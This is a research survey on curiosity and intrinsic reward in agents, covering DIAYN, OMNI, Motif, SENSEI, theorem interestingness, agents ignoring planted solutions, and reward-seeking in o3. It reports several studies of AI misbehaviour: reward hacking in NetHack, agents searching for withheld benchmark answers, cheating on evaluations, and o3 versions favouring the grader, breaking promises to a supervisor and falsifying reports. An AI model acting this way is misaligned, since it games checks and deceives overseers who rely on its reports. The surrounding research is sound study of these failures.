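Here φ is what the agent senses and a is the behaviour it chooses. The first term is high when a separate network q can identify the agent's current skill from φ. The second rewards behaviours that the agent's policy π makes unlikely, which keeps its choices varied. Like the system behind the Crafter agent, DIAYN applies empowerment to skills instead of single actions.

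The table shows how accurately a simple statistical model predicted the direction of future turns, first from internal activity and then from the speed and turning of the ball. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| | From internal activity | From movement alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity method | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

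Kutscher and colleagues emphasize the ratio because an agent can be predictable just by repeating itself. For example, another curiosity method's turns were 92.2 per cent predictable from movement alone. DIAYN's skills also differed in how strongly they favoured left or right, much as individual flies do. The researchers suggest that each fly may keep to one strategy while the population uses many.

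The ratio overstates how closely DIAYN matched the flies, because DIAYN's internal activity was about 16 percentage points more predictive than theirs. Never Give Up came much closer to the flies on each measure separately. Nine flies and one kind of decision are also a small basis for a theory of motivation.

The result gives some support to Cannell's view that general drives explain spontaneous behaviour, but it provides little evidence about innate detectors, because the test removed everything a fly might detect by sight or smell and none of the 20 rewards favoured a particular object. The researchers did build in much of the motor behaviour, taking the stepping and grooming movements from real flies.

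Kutscher and colleagues also cite experiments in which mice sought out highly variable stimulation, and their preference persisted or even grew once the stimuli were familiar. A reward for learning progress would have faded by then, so at least some animals seem to have a drive for variety itself.

### A field of reward function design

Byrnes wants researchers to study reward functions as their own subject. He complains that a 300-page reinforcement learning textbook typically spends a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how an agent can maximize it. The field he proposes would look for rewards that produce capable agents without making them ruthless. Neuroscientists would study how innate drives lead people to feel compassion and follow social norms, and AI researchers would try to invent rewards that no animal has.

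Byrnes is particularly interested in rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. Most existing rewards depend only on the agent's actions and their results, and he calls these behaviourist. A behaviourist reward punishes an agent only for lies that are caught, so the agent may learn to lie more carefully. Curiosity is one of the few familiar exceptions, since it depends on the agent's predictions. A Thought Assessor is another, because it takes the agent's own concepts as input. Byrnes mainly has in mind future systems that learn as brains do, but he thinks the argument about lying also applies to language models whose abilities come mostly from reinforcement learning.

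Human social drives would need changes before being copied into an artificial agent. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes distinguishes Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding, from Approval Reward, which makes being admired rewarding. A powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone on a heroin drip. Approval Reward leads people to take pride in being honest and helpful, but Byrnes is unsure whether this would survive in an agent too powerful to be caught.

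Such an agent would also have to identify who deserves its sympathy. People seem to start from innate cues such as faces, speech sounds, ways of walking and soft touch, but they generalize from these cues differently, so some care about the feelings of flies and others don't. An artificial agent with similar cues could ignore humans or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

Developers can build a capable agent without social drives. Byrnes points out that some sociopaths are highly competent despite apparently lacking several of these drives. He therefore expects developers to build in curiosity and whatever goal they want, such as a larger bank balance, and to leave out compassion unless somebody works out how to program it.

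### The robot's built-in alarms

Suppose a designer gives the household robot detectors for rising smoke, a low battery, human voices and shapes that expand towards the camera. The designer adds curiosity and a learned predictor for each detector.

| Change | First day | After months of learning |
|---|---|---|
| Curtain moves | Low, unless it blows towards the camera | Low, with the same exception |
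| Radio hisses | Low: no voice to detect | Low |
| Battery falls from 20 to 19 | Low until the detector's threshold | Higher if the robot expects to be far from its dock |
| Smoke reading rises from 2 to 3 | Highest | Highest |
| Lamp comes on at the robot's press | Middle, from curiosity | Low |

The robot ranks the smoke first even though it has never encountered a fire. But a fixed detector that responds to a rise from 2 to 3 will go off about 30 times a month, mostly because of toast. Raising its threshold to 10 would prevent these false alarms, but the detector would also respond later to a real fire.

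The predictor helps in situations that the smoke gauge can't register. If the robot has learned what ovens do and hears that someone left one on, it can react before there is any smoke. It would not react this way to hearing that a child had swallowed a coin, unless the designer had also built in something that responds to a person in distress.

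## Using language models' sense of what is interesting

Since 2023, several research groups have described events or tasks to a language model, asked which ones deserve an agent's attention, and trained the agent on the answers. A language model can recognize danger that nobody built a detector for. For example, a robot with a few built-in alarms might ignore the news that a child had swallowed a coin, but a language model can connect it with danger because it was trained on a great deal of writing about such accidents.

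### OMNI

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) starts from a weakness of learning progress, which rewards an agent for whatever it is getting better at. In the paper's example, an agent keeps rearranging silverware. Each arrangement is slightly new and learnable, so the agent could keep earning reward without trying anything else.

OMNI chooses training tasks in three steps:

1. The system regularly tests the agent and keeps two running averages of its success rate at each task, one slower to change than the other. The gap between them measures learning progress, after an adjustment that magnifies changes at low success rates. The gap counts in either direction, so a task also gains weight if the agent is forgetting it.
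2. A language model receives a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well and a list of tasks to judge. The prompt asks which of these people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, the system multiplies its weight by 0.001.
3. The system converts the weights into probabilities, draws tasks at random accordingly and trains the agent on them.

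Suppose an agent is improving equally fast at making a stone pickaxe and at nine chores that involve collecting two pieces of wood, three pieces, and so on up to ten. With the first step alone, the pickaxe gets a tenth of the training. If the language model labels the nine chores boring, the pickaxe gets 1 / (1 + 9 × 0.001), or about 99 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in the game Crafter, without its survival element. They chose 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a certain number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent would always fail. GPT-3 judged the tasks. They also tested it in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from chains of instructions, where GPT-4 judged the tasks. In a third environment, a simulated kitchen with no limit on the number of tasks, GPT-4 invented new tasks and wrote the conditions for checking whether the agent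 had completed them.

| How the system chose tasks | Crafter tasks learned, of 105 possible | Interesting Crafter tasks learned, of 15 | BabyAI tasks learned | Kitchen tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 8 | 13 |

A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent in the kitchen environment. OMNI's agent learned more Crafter tasks overall even though it rarely trained on the boring ones, which suggests that skills from the other tasks carried over to them.

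In Crafter and BabyAI, the language model did almost as well as an oracle that the researchers built to identify the interesting tasks. However, the researchers had added the boring tasks themselves, and most people would recognize "collect seven wood" as a variation on "collect six wood". The models also handled synonyms and combinations of two tasks. The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the two comparison methods drew from random tasks, most of which were too hard, so some of OMNI's lead there came from GPT-4 suggesting feasible tasks, not just interesting ones.

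### Tasks written as code

In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), the language model also creates the environment. It proposes a task in words, then writes code for a simulated world, a reward and a test of success. An archive records which tasks agents have learned and which they have failed. The model bases each proposal on a few related tasks from the archive, and a second check discards any proposal that is not interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive.

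In one run, agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, so the system created a bridge with both. When an agent failed an obstacle course, the system produced one with fewer obstacles. Agents learned 16 tasks in that run and failed 6, and the second check rejected 1 as uninteresting.

Faldor and colleagues also ran the system without having it judge which tasks were interesting, and the tasks it produced were significantly less varied. With the full system, agents solved more new tasks that a language model considered interesting. This result is weaker evidence, because a system that uses a language model to select interesting tasks has an advantage when a language model judges the results.

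### Motif

OMNI uses the language model's judgement to choose tasks, but the agent's reward comes from completing them. In Motif, the judgement itself becomes the reward. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, tested this on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. Between 10 and 20 per cent of NetHack's screens show a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." Motif uses these messages as captions:

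1. The researchers collected messages from the games of an existing agent. They showed pairs of them to the language model Llama 2, which picked the better message or neither.
2. A small network learned to give each message a score r that reproduces these choices. It treats the probability of preferring message a to message b as exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))). If an opening door scores 2 and a bump into a wall scores 0, the model should prefer the door 88 per cent of the time.
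3. A new agent played the game with this score as its reward. Low scores counted as zero, and the reward for a message shrank each time it reappeared in the same game, so the agent could not profit much from opening one door over and over.

The agent never received the game's own score, but it scored higher than an agent trained to maximize that score. It killed more monsters and stayed alive longer, while the score-trained agent rushed down to levels it was too weak to survive. Klissarov and colleagues point out that Motif gives a reward before a discovery is made, for events that tend to lead to one, such as a door opening. In that respect the reward resembles a value function, except that the agent didn't have to learn it from experience.

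The standard prompt instructed Llama 2 to prefer killing monsters, collecting gold and descending through the dungeon, so the researchers had supplied part of the ranking. The agent still played well without these hints, but less well than with them. Changing one sentence of the prompt changed what the agent pursued. With a preference for gold, it collected 106 per cent more gold than it did without hints, and with a preference for combat, it made 150 per cent more kills. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) describes a later system in which a language model labels single messages as helpful or unhelpful instead of comparing pairs, but the prompt contains similar hints.

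Motif also led an agent to cheat. In one task, the agent earned a large reward for finding a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. With both that reward and Motif's, it succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, but it almost never left the first level. It had learned to kill a yellow mold, eat the corpse and hallucinate. If a nearby monster then looked like the oracle, the game recorded a success. An agent with only the game's reward did not learn this trick. With Motif's reward, the agent had learned to survive long enough to exploit the flaw in the game's test. When the researchers reworded the prompt without really changing its meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

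NetHack's designers chose which events to describe in messages, but most camera images come without descriptions. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) therefore had GPT-4 judge which of two images was more interesting, over many pairs, and trained a world model to predict how interesting each situation would be. At a simulated desk, their robot handled most objects more often than a robot rewarded for uncertainty, which mainly stretched its arm.

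In a small NetHack-style world, an agent rewarded only for interest carried a key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it without opening it. It was already earning reward there, and opening the chest would have ended the game and the reward. Sancaktar and colleagues fixed this by adding a reward for uncertainty, which counts for more once the agent has reached an interesting place. The method still depends on the camera, and GPT-4's judgements got worse when one object hid another.

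### What makes a theorem interesting?

These experiments show that language models' judgements can help agents learn, but they don't measure how closely those judgements match what people value. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, tested this in mathematics, where people leave a record of the results they consider important. The main source was Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics with 237,115 theorems written by hand. Gangloff recorded which theorems mathematicians had singled out by listing them among the main results of their file (3,205 theorems), including them in a curated list such as "100 theorems", or naming them (1,684 theorems).

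Gangloff then described each theorem by features available as soon as it is proved. These features include the length of the statement, the length of the proof relative to the statement, the longest chain of earlier results it depends on, the range of subfields it draws on, its novelty, and how unlikely its wording is according to a language model. A logistic regression learned a weight for each feature from the mathematicians' selections. For comparison, the language model Qwen2.5-32B rated each theorem from 0 to 9.

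The table shows how often each method ranked a selected theorem above an unselected one from the same subfield. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Longest chain of earlier results | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later use by other theorems | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All features available at the time of proof | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
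| Language model, shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model together | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combination of features did better than any single feature, and adding later use did not improve it. When the language model also received the proof, it matched the features on main results and named theorems and beat them by 0.045 on curated lists. Gangloff attributes this lead to knowledge of the canon, the theorems that mathematicians teach and survey. The model did even better on papers that appeared after its release, so it was not simply remembering particular papers. The model dates from 2024, so a current one may do better.

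The three groups of mathematicians largely agreed. One shared set of weights scored 0.758 on main results, compared with 0.783 for weights fitted to main results alone. The shared weights therefore achieved 91 per cent of the fitted weights' improvement over guessing (0.5), and 98 or 99 per cent for the other two groups. Under the shared weights, a theorem scores higher if it has a short statement and a long proof that rests on a deep chain of results from several subfields. It scores lower if its statement is surprising to a language model, so a mathematician's interest differs from the surprise that many curious agents seek.

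The ugly duckling theorem shows that unequal weights are needed, and Gangloff's method gets them from choices that people have already made. It needs a large record of such choices, which few households keep.

### What a machine should learn next

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, object that OMNI in effect selects for what a human would want to learn next. Humans and machines have different knowledge and learn in different ways, so a lesson that helps one may be useless to the other. A language model also has no special ability to judge how much it could still learn from something. In fields unexplored by people, it may be unable to distinguish a promising direction from a dead end.

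Herrmann and Schmidhuber's alternative builds on Schmidhuber's earlier idea of compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its data. The agent gets that reward only after it has found the description. They want to predict the progress in advance, so that an agent can decide what to work on.

They imagine a learner that tries larger and larger models of some data. For long stretches, a larger model brings no overall saving. Occasionally it captures a new pattern, and the total description gets shorter. Suppose the last such breakthrough came at a model size of m bits and the learner has now reached t bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call t − m the stagnation length and prove that the probability of another breakthrough is roughly

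2^−(t − m)

Without a correction that depends on the length of the data, the chance is 1 in 8 after 3 bits of stagnation and about 1 in 1,000 after 10. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter, whereas many systems that use learning progress favour the task with the largest recent improvement.

The prediction also depends on which data the world is likely to contain. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare a world where short data are more likely with one where data that short programs can produce are more likely. If the best description so far is 20 bits longer than t, a further breakthrough is about 19 times as likely in the second world, and the expected saving is about 95 times as large. If data that fast programs can produce are also more likely, the learner should expect almost no further progress.

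The proofs involve running times far too long for any real computer, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each. Each system had between 34 million and 2.3 billion such programs. In all three, the longer an output's description had gone without getting shorter, the less it shortened afterwards on average. These were tiny programs rather than learning agents, and nobody has yet compared the measure with a language model's judgement.

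The objection applies less to OMNI, which measures the agent's own progress in Crafter and BabyAI and uses the language model only to remove tasks that people would find trivial. It also applies less to SENSEI, which takes the agent's own uncertainty into account. It applies more to Motif, whose reward depends entirely on Llama 2's evaluation of the messages. Herrmann and Schmidhuber also accept that an agent can predict progress better if it recognizes the kind of data it is dealing with. A language model could supply some of that knowledge.

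Their argument is strong for deciding what an agent should practise next, but much weaker for deciding which changes matter to people, because people set that standard. Under the stagnation rule, as under a reward for learning progress, the robot would leave a smouldering cable once it could predict the steady rise in smoke. A language model can connect the smoke with danger to the family because people have written so many warnings about smoke, but this knowledge doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

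The model still has to be asked the right question. If asked which change is most interesting, it might choose an elephant in the garden over a low battery, but if asked which could hurt someone, it would choose smoke in the kitchen over both.

### Inherited bias and unfamiliar situations

A ranking taken from human choices reflects the reasons behind them, including bad ones. Gangloff notes that mathematicians cite and name results by well-known authors more often than equally interesting results by others. Mathlib covers mostly undergraduate and classical graduate mathematics, and the study leaves out applied mathematicians and the scientists who use their work. An agent that adopted the shared weights would also tend to pass over theorems with unusual wording, which may include some of the most original.

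Training can add to such a bias. Sancaktar and colleagues found that their agent partly reinforced whatever the first round of exploration had favoured, because GPT-4 could compare only images from that round. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to show flaws once a system optimizes against it, and suggest correcting it with regular human feedback.

In Gangloff's study, language models did worse when they had less established opinion to draw on. Mathlib's files also list their main definitions. A new definition is valuable mainly for the theorems it later makes possible, and the language model scored only 0.549 at picking out the main definitions, close to guessing. The features available in advance scored 0.609, and later use scored 0.677. Trivial variations are also much harder to recognize in mathematics than in a game about collecting wood. When the model had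 to pick a real theorem from a group that also contained dull variants of it, it succeeded in 45 per cent of groups, compared with 26 per cent for guessing.

Homes also contain things that nobody has written about. A click from one boiler may mean that a valve is about to fail, which only someone who has lived with that boiler would know. A robot could learn this from experience if the valve failed often enough. For a resident who depends on a ventilator plugged into the wall, a flickering lamp may be an early sign of a dangerous power cut, although most writing describes a flicker as a nuisance. The resident can tell the robot this in a sentence, much as one sentence made the NetHack agent collect more gold, without having to work out how many points to subtract for a flicker.

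## What language-model agents notice and ignore

A language model can usually pick out what matters when asked to, but an agent built on one must also notice things nobody has asked about. The model receives a task and chooses a command. Other software runs the command and adds the output to the model's context, the text it uses to choose the next command. The agent's observations are therefore file listings, error messages and help pages. Its training on human writing, its instructions, and reinforcement learning on earlier tasks shape which lines it treats as important.

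### Answers in plain sight

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents act on useful information they did not expect to find. They call this environmental curiosity, the capability to recognize and investigate unexpected but relevant observations. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks:

- Terminal-Bench consists of command-line jobs such as processing data. The solution was in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder.
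- SWE-Bench Verified consists of real bugs in software projects. The solution was in the same kind of file.
- AppWorld consists of everyday chores in simulated apps, such as sending messages. A help page listed an extra command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

Each model made ten attempts at every task. The researchers recorded whether the solution appeared in the agent's context (seen) and whether the agent then referred to it in a command, for example to open or run the file (used). The table gives both as percentages of all attempts.

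| Model | Terminal-Bench, seen / used | SWE-Bench, seen / used | AppWorld, seen / used |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.2 / 37.1 | 98.2 / 17.4 | 97.5 / 0.5 |
| GLM-4.7 | 78.6 / 49.9 | 53.4 / 5.9 | 100 / 0.3 |
| Command A Reasoning, fine-tuned on command-line tasks | 79.7 / 50.3 | 93.9 / 14.8 | 90.8 / 6.3 |

Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents ignore most of the solutions they discover. The agents ignored far more than half on SWE-Bench and AppWorld. On Terminal-Bench, only gpt-oss-120b ignored most of the solutions it saw, using 46 per cent of them, while the other two models used about 63 per cent.

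The solutions raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate from 44.5 to 55.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench, but by only 1 point on SWE-Bench and 2.6 points on AppWorld.

Agents were also inconsistent from one attempt to the next. If an agent uses the solution in c of n attempts at a task, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include at least one use is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If an agent uses the solution in 3 of 10 attempts, the chance of at least one use is 30 per cent for one attempt and 53 per cent for two. gpt-oss-120b used the solution at least once in ten attempts on 82.5 per cent of Terminal-Bench tasks, but only 5.3 per cent of AppWorld tasks.

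A more obvious file name didn't make agents use the solution more often. In one SWE-Bench setup, agents used a file called SOLUTION.sh in 8.4 per cent of attempts. They used it in 7 per cent when the name indicated that the file held the solution to this specific task and should be read first.

### Tools, reasoning and instructions

In the main experiments, agents could act only by typing commands. Adding a text editor made them less likely to use the solutions they saw. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b's rate of use fell from 17.4 to 11.3 per cent with one version of the surrounding software and from 16.0 to 8.4 per cent with another. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with an editor start editing straight away instead of looking around first.

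The editor nevertheless helped agents fix more bugs. It raised gpt-oss-120b's success rate on the original benchmark from 5.8 to 50.8 per cent with the second version of the software. Engländer and colleagues say the configurations that maximize curiosity also perform best on the original tasks. This holds for the instructions they tried on Terminal-Bench, but not for the editor.

More reasoning made gpt-oss-120b more curious on Terminal-Bench. It used the solution in 11 per cent of attempts at low reasoning effort, 28 per cent at medium and 37 per cent at high. Only part of this increase came from seeing more solutions, because the share of seen solutions that it used also rose, from 18 to 46 per cent. On AppWorld, use stayed close to zero at every effort level.

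Instructions had a similar effect. Each of the last three rows in this table adds one instruction to "explore first".

| Instruction to gpt-oss-120b | Solution used | Success on the original Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Basic task instructions | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| Explore first | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Also be curious | 30.1% | 42.4% |
| Also reflect after each step | 30.6% | 42.9% |
| Also investigate every file found | 37.1% | 44.5% |

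The 37.1 per cent in the last row is also the main Terminal-Bench result for gpt-oss-120b. It means the model left more than half of the solutions it encountered untouched, even though it was instructed to investigate every file.

The model could use a solution once something drew its attention to it. In one test, the researchers asked the agent, as soon as the file appeared, whether anything it had observed might be relevant, and its use of the file rose to 53.3 per cent. When the task itself told the agent to find and run the file, use rose to 95 per cent and success to 81.7 per cent.

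### Narrow training

Engländer and colleagues also fine-tuned one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On the original AppWorld, the AppWorld copy succeeded in 43.8 per cent of single attempts, compared with 34.7 per cent for the broadly trained copy. But given ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy solved slightly more tasks, 64.3 per cent against 62.0. It also used the planted solution at least once on 41.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 26.9 per cent for the AppWorld copy. The narrower training seems to have made the agent more reliable at one way of working and less likely to try others.

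Training on the same kind of task doesn't always reduce curiosity. On SWE-Bench, a copy trained on software repairs used the solution in 21.5 per cent of attempts, while the copy trained on command-line tasks did so in 14.8 per cent. This comparison comes from a single training run.

The researchers suspect the cause is the examples agents learn from. In a typical example, an expert runs a command and gets roughly the expected output, so the agent learns to fetch particular information and has little practice with surprises. The researchers tried three kinds of fine-tuning to correct this, including training on examples in which files disappeared and came back partway through a task. None made the agents use solutions more often.

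Reinforcement learning can narrow exploration. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had no task except to explore and gather useful information. After reinforcement learning to complete tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B covered 18.8 per cent of the checkpoints the researchers defined, down from 28.5 per cent before it.

### Did the agents think it was cheating?

Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 classify the attempts in which an agent saw the solution and didn't use it, based on the agent's written reasoning over the next three turns. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in 50 per cent of these attempts, mentioned it without following it up in another 44.6 per cent, and stated a preference for its own approach in 4.9 per cent. An agent might also recognize a solution and not use it because doing so looks like cheating or because it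 suspects a trap, but GLM-4.7 found no case of a suspected trap on any benchmark.

There was no separate category for cheating, so an agent that objected to cheating would probably have been counted as preferring its own approach. Written reasoning can also leave out an agent's motives. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models often broke the rules of a test without discussing it in their reasoning. An agent could also obey a rule without discussing it.

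Reluctance to cheat probably explains little of the Terminal-Bench result. When the researchers put the solution in a file called README.md, gpt-oss-120b used it in 37.5 per cent of attempts, almost exactly as often as when the file was called solution.sh. Nothing about the name README.md suggests that opening the file would be cheating. The message asking the agent to reconsider its observations also raised use, although it gave no permission for anything. Reluctance to cheat could explain more on AppWorld, where the help page stated exactly what the command would do.

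Whether an agent should use a solution it finds depends on the situation. Someone who wants a bug fixed would be glad if the agent found a finished repair in the folder, but someone testing the agent's programming skill would not. How often an agent uses such solutions therefore reflects both how well it notices relevant information and how willing it is to take a shortcut.

### Newer models

The models that Engländer and colleagues tested were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and no one seems to have directly replicated the work on newer ones. Some related experiments suggest that the problem persists. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested whether agents discover recent changes in the world that affect their answers. Frontier agents almost always found a change when asked about it directly, but often missed it when the request didn't mention it. As on Terminal-Bench, more reasoning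 helped, mainly because it led agents to check.

An agent sometimes needs to notice that looking at something would do harm. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) built 60 small worlds in which an agent could read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Anything it had read became fixed, so reading the wrong record could make the necessary change impossible. GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 played perfectly without this rule. With it, they read the harmful record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts. One reminder in the rules prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and a reminder on every record prevented most of them.

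A narrow task can also lead an agent to miss a danger or a failure. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes models that leave out safety-critical signals when given a specific task, although they can report the same signals without one. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system in which a simulated robot never touched its target object in 1,280 episodes. Every episode was reported as completing normally, and the system did not detect the problem.

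Other experiments seem to show the opposite, because the agents looked for answers they were not supposed to have. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 tasks from large software projects, in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly all the models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, searched for the answers anyway, mostly on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, apart from one search that Gui considers ordinary engineering.

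These findings are compatible with those of Engländer and colleagues. Gui's agents were searching for something they had reason to expect, whereas the agents in the earlier experiments came across the answer while looking for something else. In one of Gui's cases, a DeepSeek model reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that such benchmarks sometimes contain the later, corrected version. Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked their answers, which would mean that training taught the models where to look, but Gui did not test this explanation.

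Newer models might well use more of the planted solutions, but it would be hard to tell why. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. AISI found that every model it examined cheated sometimes, with no clear trend as models became more capable. In a fair replication, researchers would need to tell agents explicitly whether they may use everything they find. They could also give agents a way to report problems, since *Beyond the Task* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents with that option reported broken tests instead of exploiting them.

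### Five conditions for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) argue that current language-model agents explore by chance, not out of curiosity. They reason that a model's weights stay fixed while it works, so the same context always gives the same probabilities for the next word. Developers can make the choice of words more random, generate many answers and keep the best, or add documents to the context. These methods change the model's input or how its output is sampled, but the model learns nothing about its environment.

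One proposal sets out five conditions for calling an agent curious. Suppose an agent is working with an unfamiliar program whose "save" command adds to a file instead of replacing it.

1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions. It expects "save" to replace the old file.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes. It finds both versions in the file and now expects "save" to add text.
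3. It chooses actions partly because they should improve its predictions. It tries "save" on an empty file to make sure.
4. The improvement outlasts the context. A week later, with none of the earlier text in front of it, the agent still knows what "save" does.
5. It chooses for itself what to investigate. Nobody asked it to study the program.

An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious about a subject that somebody has given it. The fifth condition applies only to open-ended work, where nobody supplies the subject. Some methods that developers call curiosity fail the first condition, because they reward a model for unusual wording in its own answers, and that wording contains no information about how the environment works.

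Amayuelas and colleagues name three systems that come close to meeting the full list of conditions. WorldLLM writes hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language, seeks observations that those hypotheses predict badly, and revises the hypotheses. AutoDiscovery picks hypotheses to test on real data according to how much the results change a language model's beliefs. SENSEI, the robot system, adds a reward for uncertainty to GPT-4's judgements of interest. None of the three fully meets the fifth condition. SENSEI, for example, settles what counts as interesting before exploration begins.

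### Learning within the context

One reply is that a language model does learn during a task, although its weights don't change. Once its context shows that "save" doubled the file, the model considers it more likely that "save" will add text next time. Some researchers describe this as Bayesian inference, in which each observation shifts the model towards the explanation that fits best.

Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. They deny that it satisfies the third, because the agent still chooses its actions to complete the task rather than to improve its predictions. They also deny that it satisfies the fourth, because the improvement disappears when the observations drop out of the context.

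The fourth condition is easier to meet because an agent can save what it has learned to a file and read it later. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that a system with this kind of memory could qualify.

The disagreement is over the third condition. A coding agent often runs a test to find out which of two explanations for a bug is correct, but it seeks that information in order to fix the bug. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest offering an agent several actions that are about equally useful for its task and checking whether it prefers the most informative one. The second part of their proposal is to remove the agent's curiosity signal and check that the preference disappears. A language model usually has no separate signal to remove, so only the first part is easy to apply. For systems whose workings nobody can inspect, Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that curiosity has not been demonstrated,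 which is a weaker claim than their title makes.

Engländer and colleagues measured what agents did with information, not how well the agents predicted anything. But Amayuelas and colleagues also cite the planted solutions as evidence that agents with tools don't measurably improve their predictions. An agent could correctly predict that solution.sh contains the answer and still not open it. Even an agent that met the first four conditions might ignore the file because something else in the folder offered more to learn.

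### What the grader rewards

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent pay more attention to certain information. During this training, an automated grader scores the model's answers. In one example from OpenAI, a user asked a partly trained version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The grader usually rewards what the user wants, so a model whose goal is to satisfy the user and one whose goal is to satisfy the grader behave the same way. This resembles goal misgeneralization, as when an agent trained to collect a coin learns to run to the wall beside it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two goals by giving models false beliefs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (full paper titled *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief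 Updates*).

The researchers used fine-tuning because a capable model may recognize a claim in its prompt as a test. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If the first copy uses the style its documents say the grader prefers 90 per cent of the time, and the second copy uses that style 10 per cent of the time, the gap in the grader's favour is 80 percentage points.

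A single set of documents would not have been enough, because a model that learned only that the grader liked a style might use it because it inferred that users liked it too, or simply because it had just been trained on so much text about it. When the grader and users have opposite preferences, the model can satisfy only one of them.

The researchers tested four versions of o3 saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run, none of which had safety training. When documents described a conflict between the grader and users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law, later versions sided with the grader more often, averaged over 14 coding tests. When the conflict was between two of the other parties, their preference between the two changed much less. The trend toward the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

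They then tested whether the model would choose honesty over finishing a task. They made it promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it read any of these documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty nearly stopped the lying. The model may have assumed from the start that finishing mattered most. A second test, of whether the model would falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

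The method also identified models that other researchers had trained to cheat on coding tests. The average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points in a version of gpt-oss-120b with this training and 33 points in the ordinary version.

These results suggest that reinforcement learning made the grader's supposed wishes more salient, meaning that they influenced the model's behavior more. They don't show that later versions were better at noticing a grader, because the researchers supplied the beliefs. The example of the odd number suggests that a model can pick up such a cue unprompted, but Højmark and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common this is.

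The evidence for a trend during training also comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The fine-tuning may have changed the models in other ways. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, such as better recall of the documents in later versions, and found none that accounted for the trend. Because the versions had no safety training, the figure of 87 per cent doesn't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The test can't show why a model sides with the grader, since a model that valued approval for its own sake would get the same result as one that sought approval to avoid being retrained.
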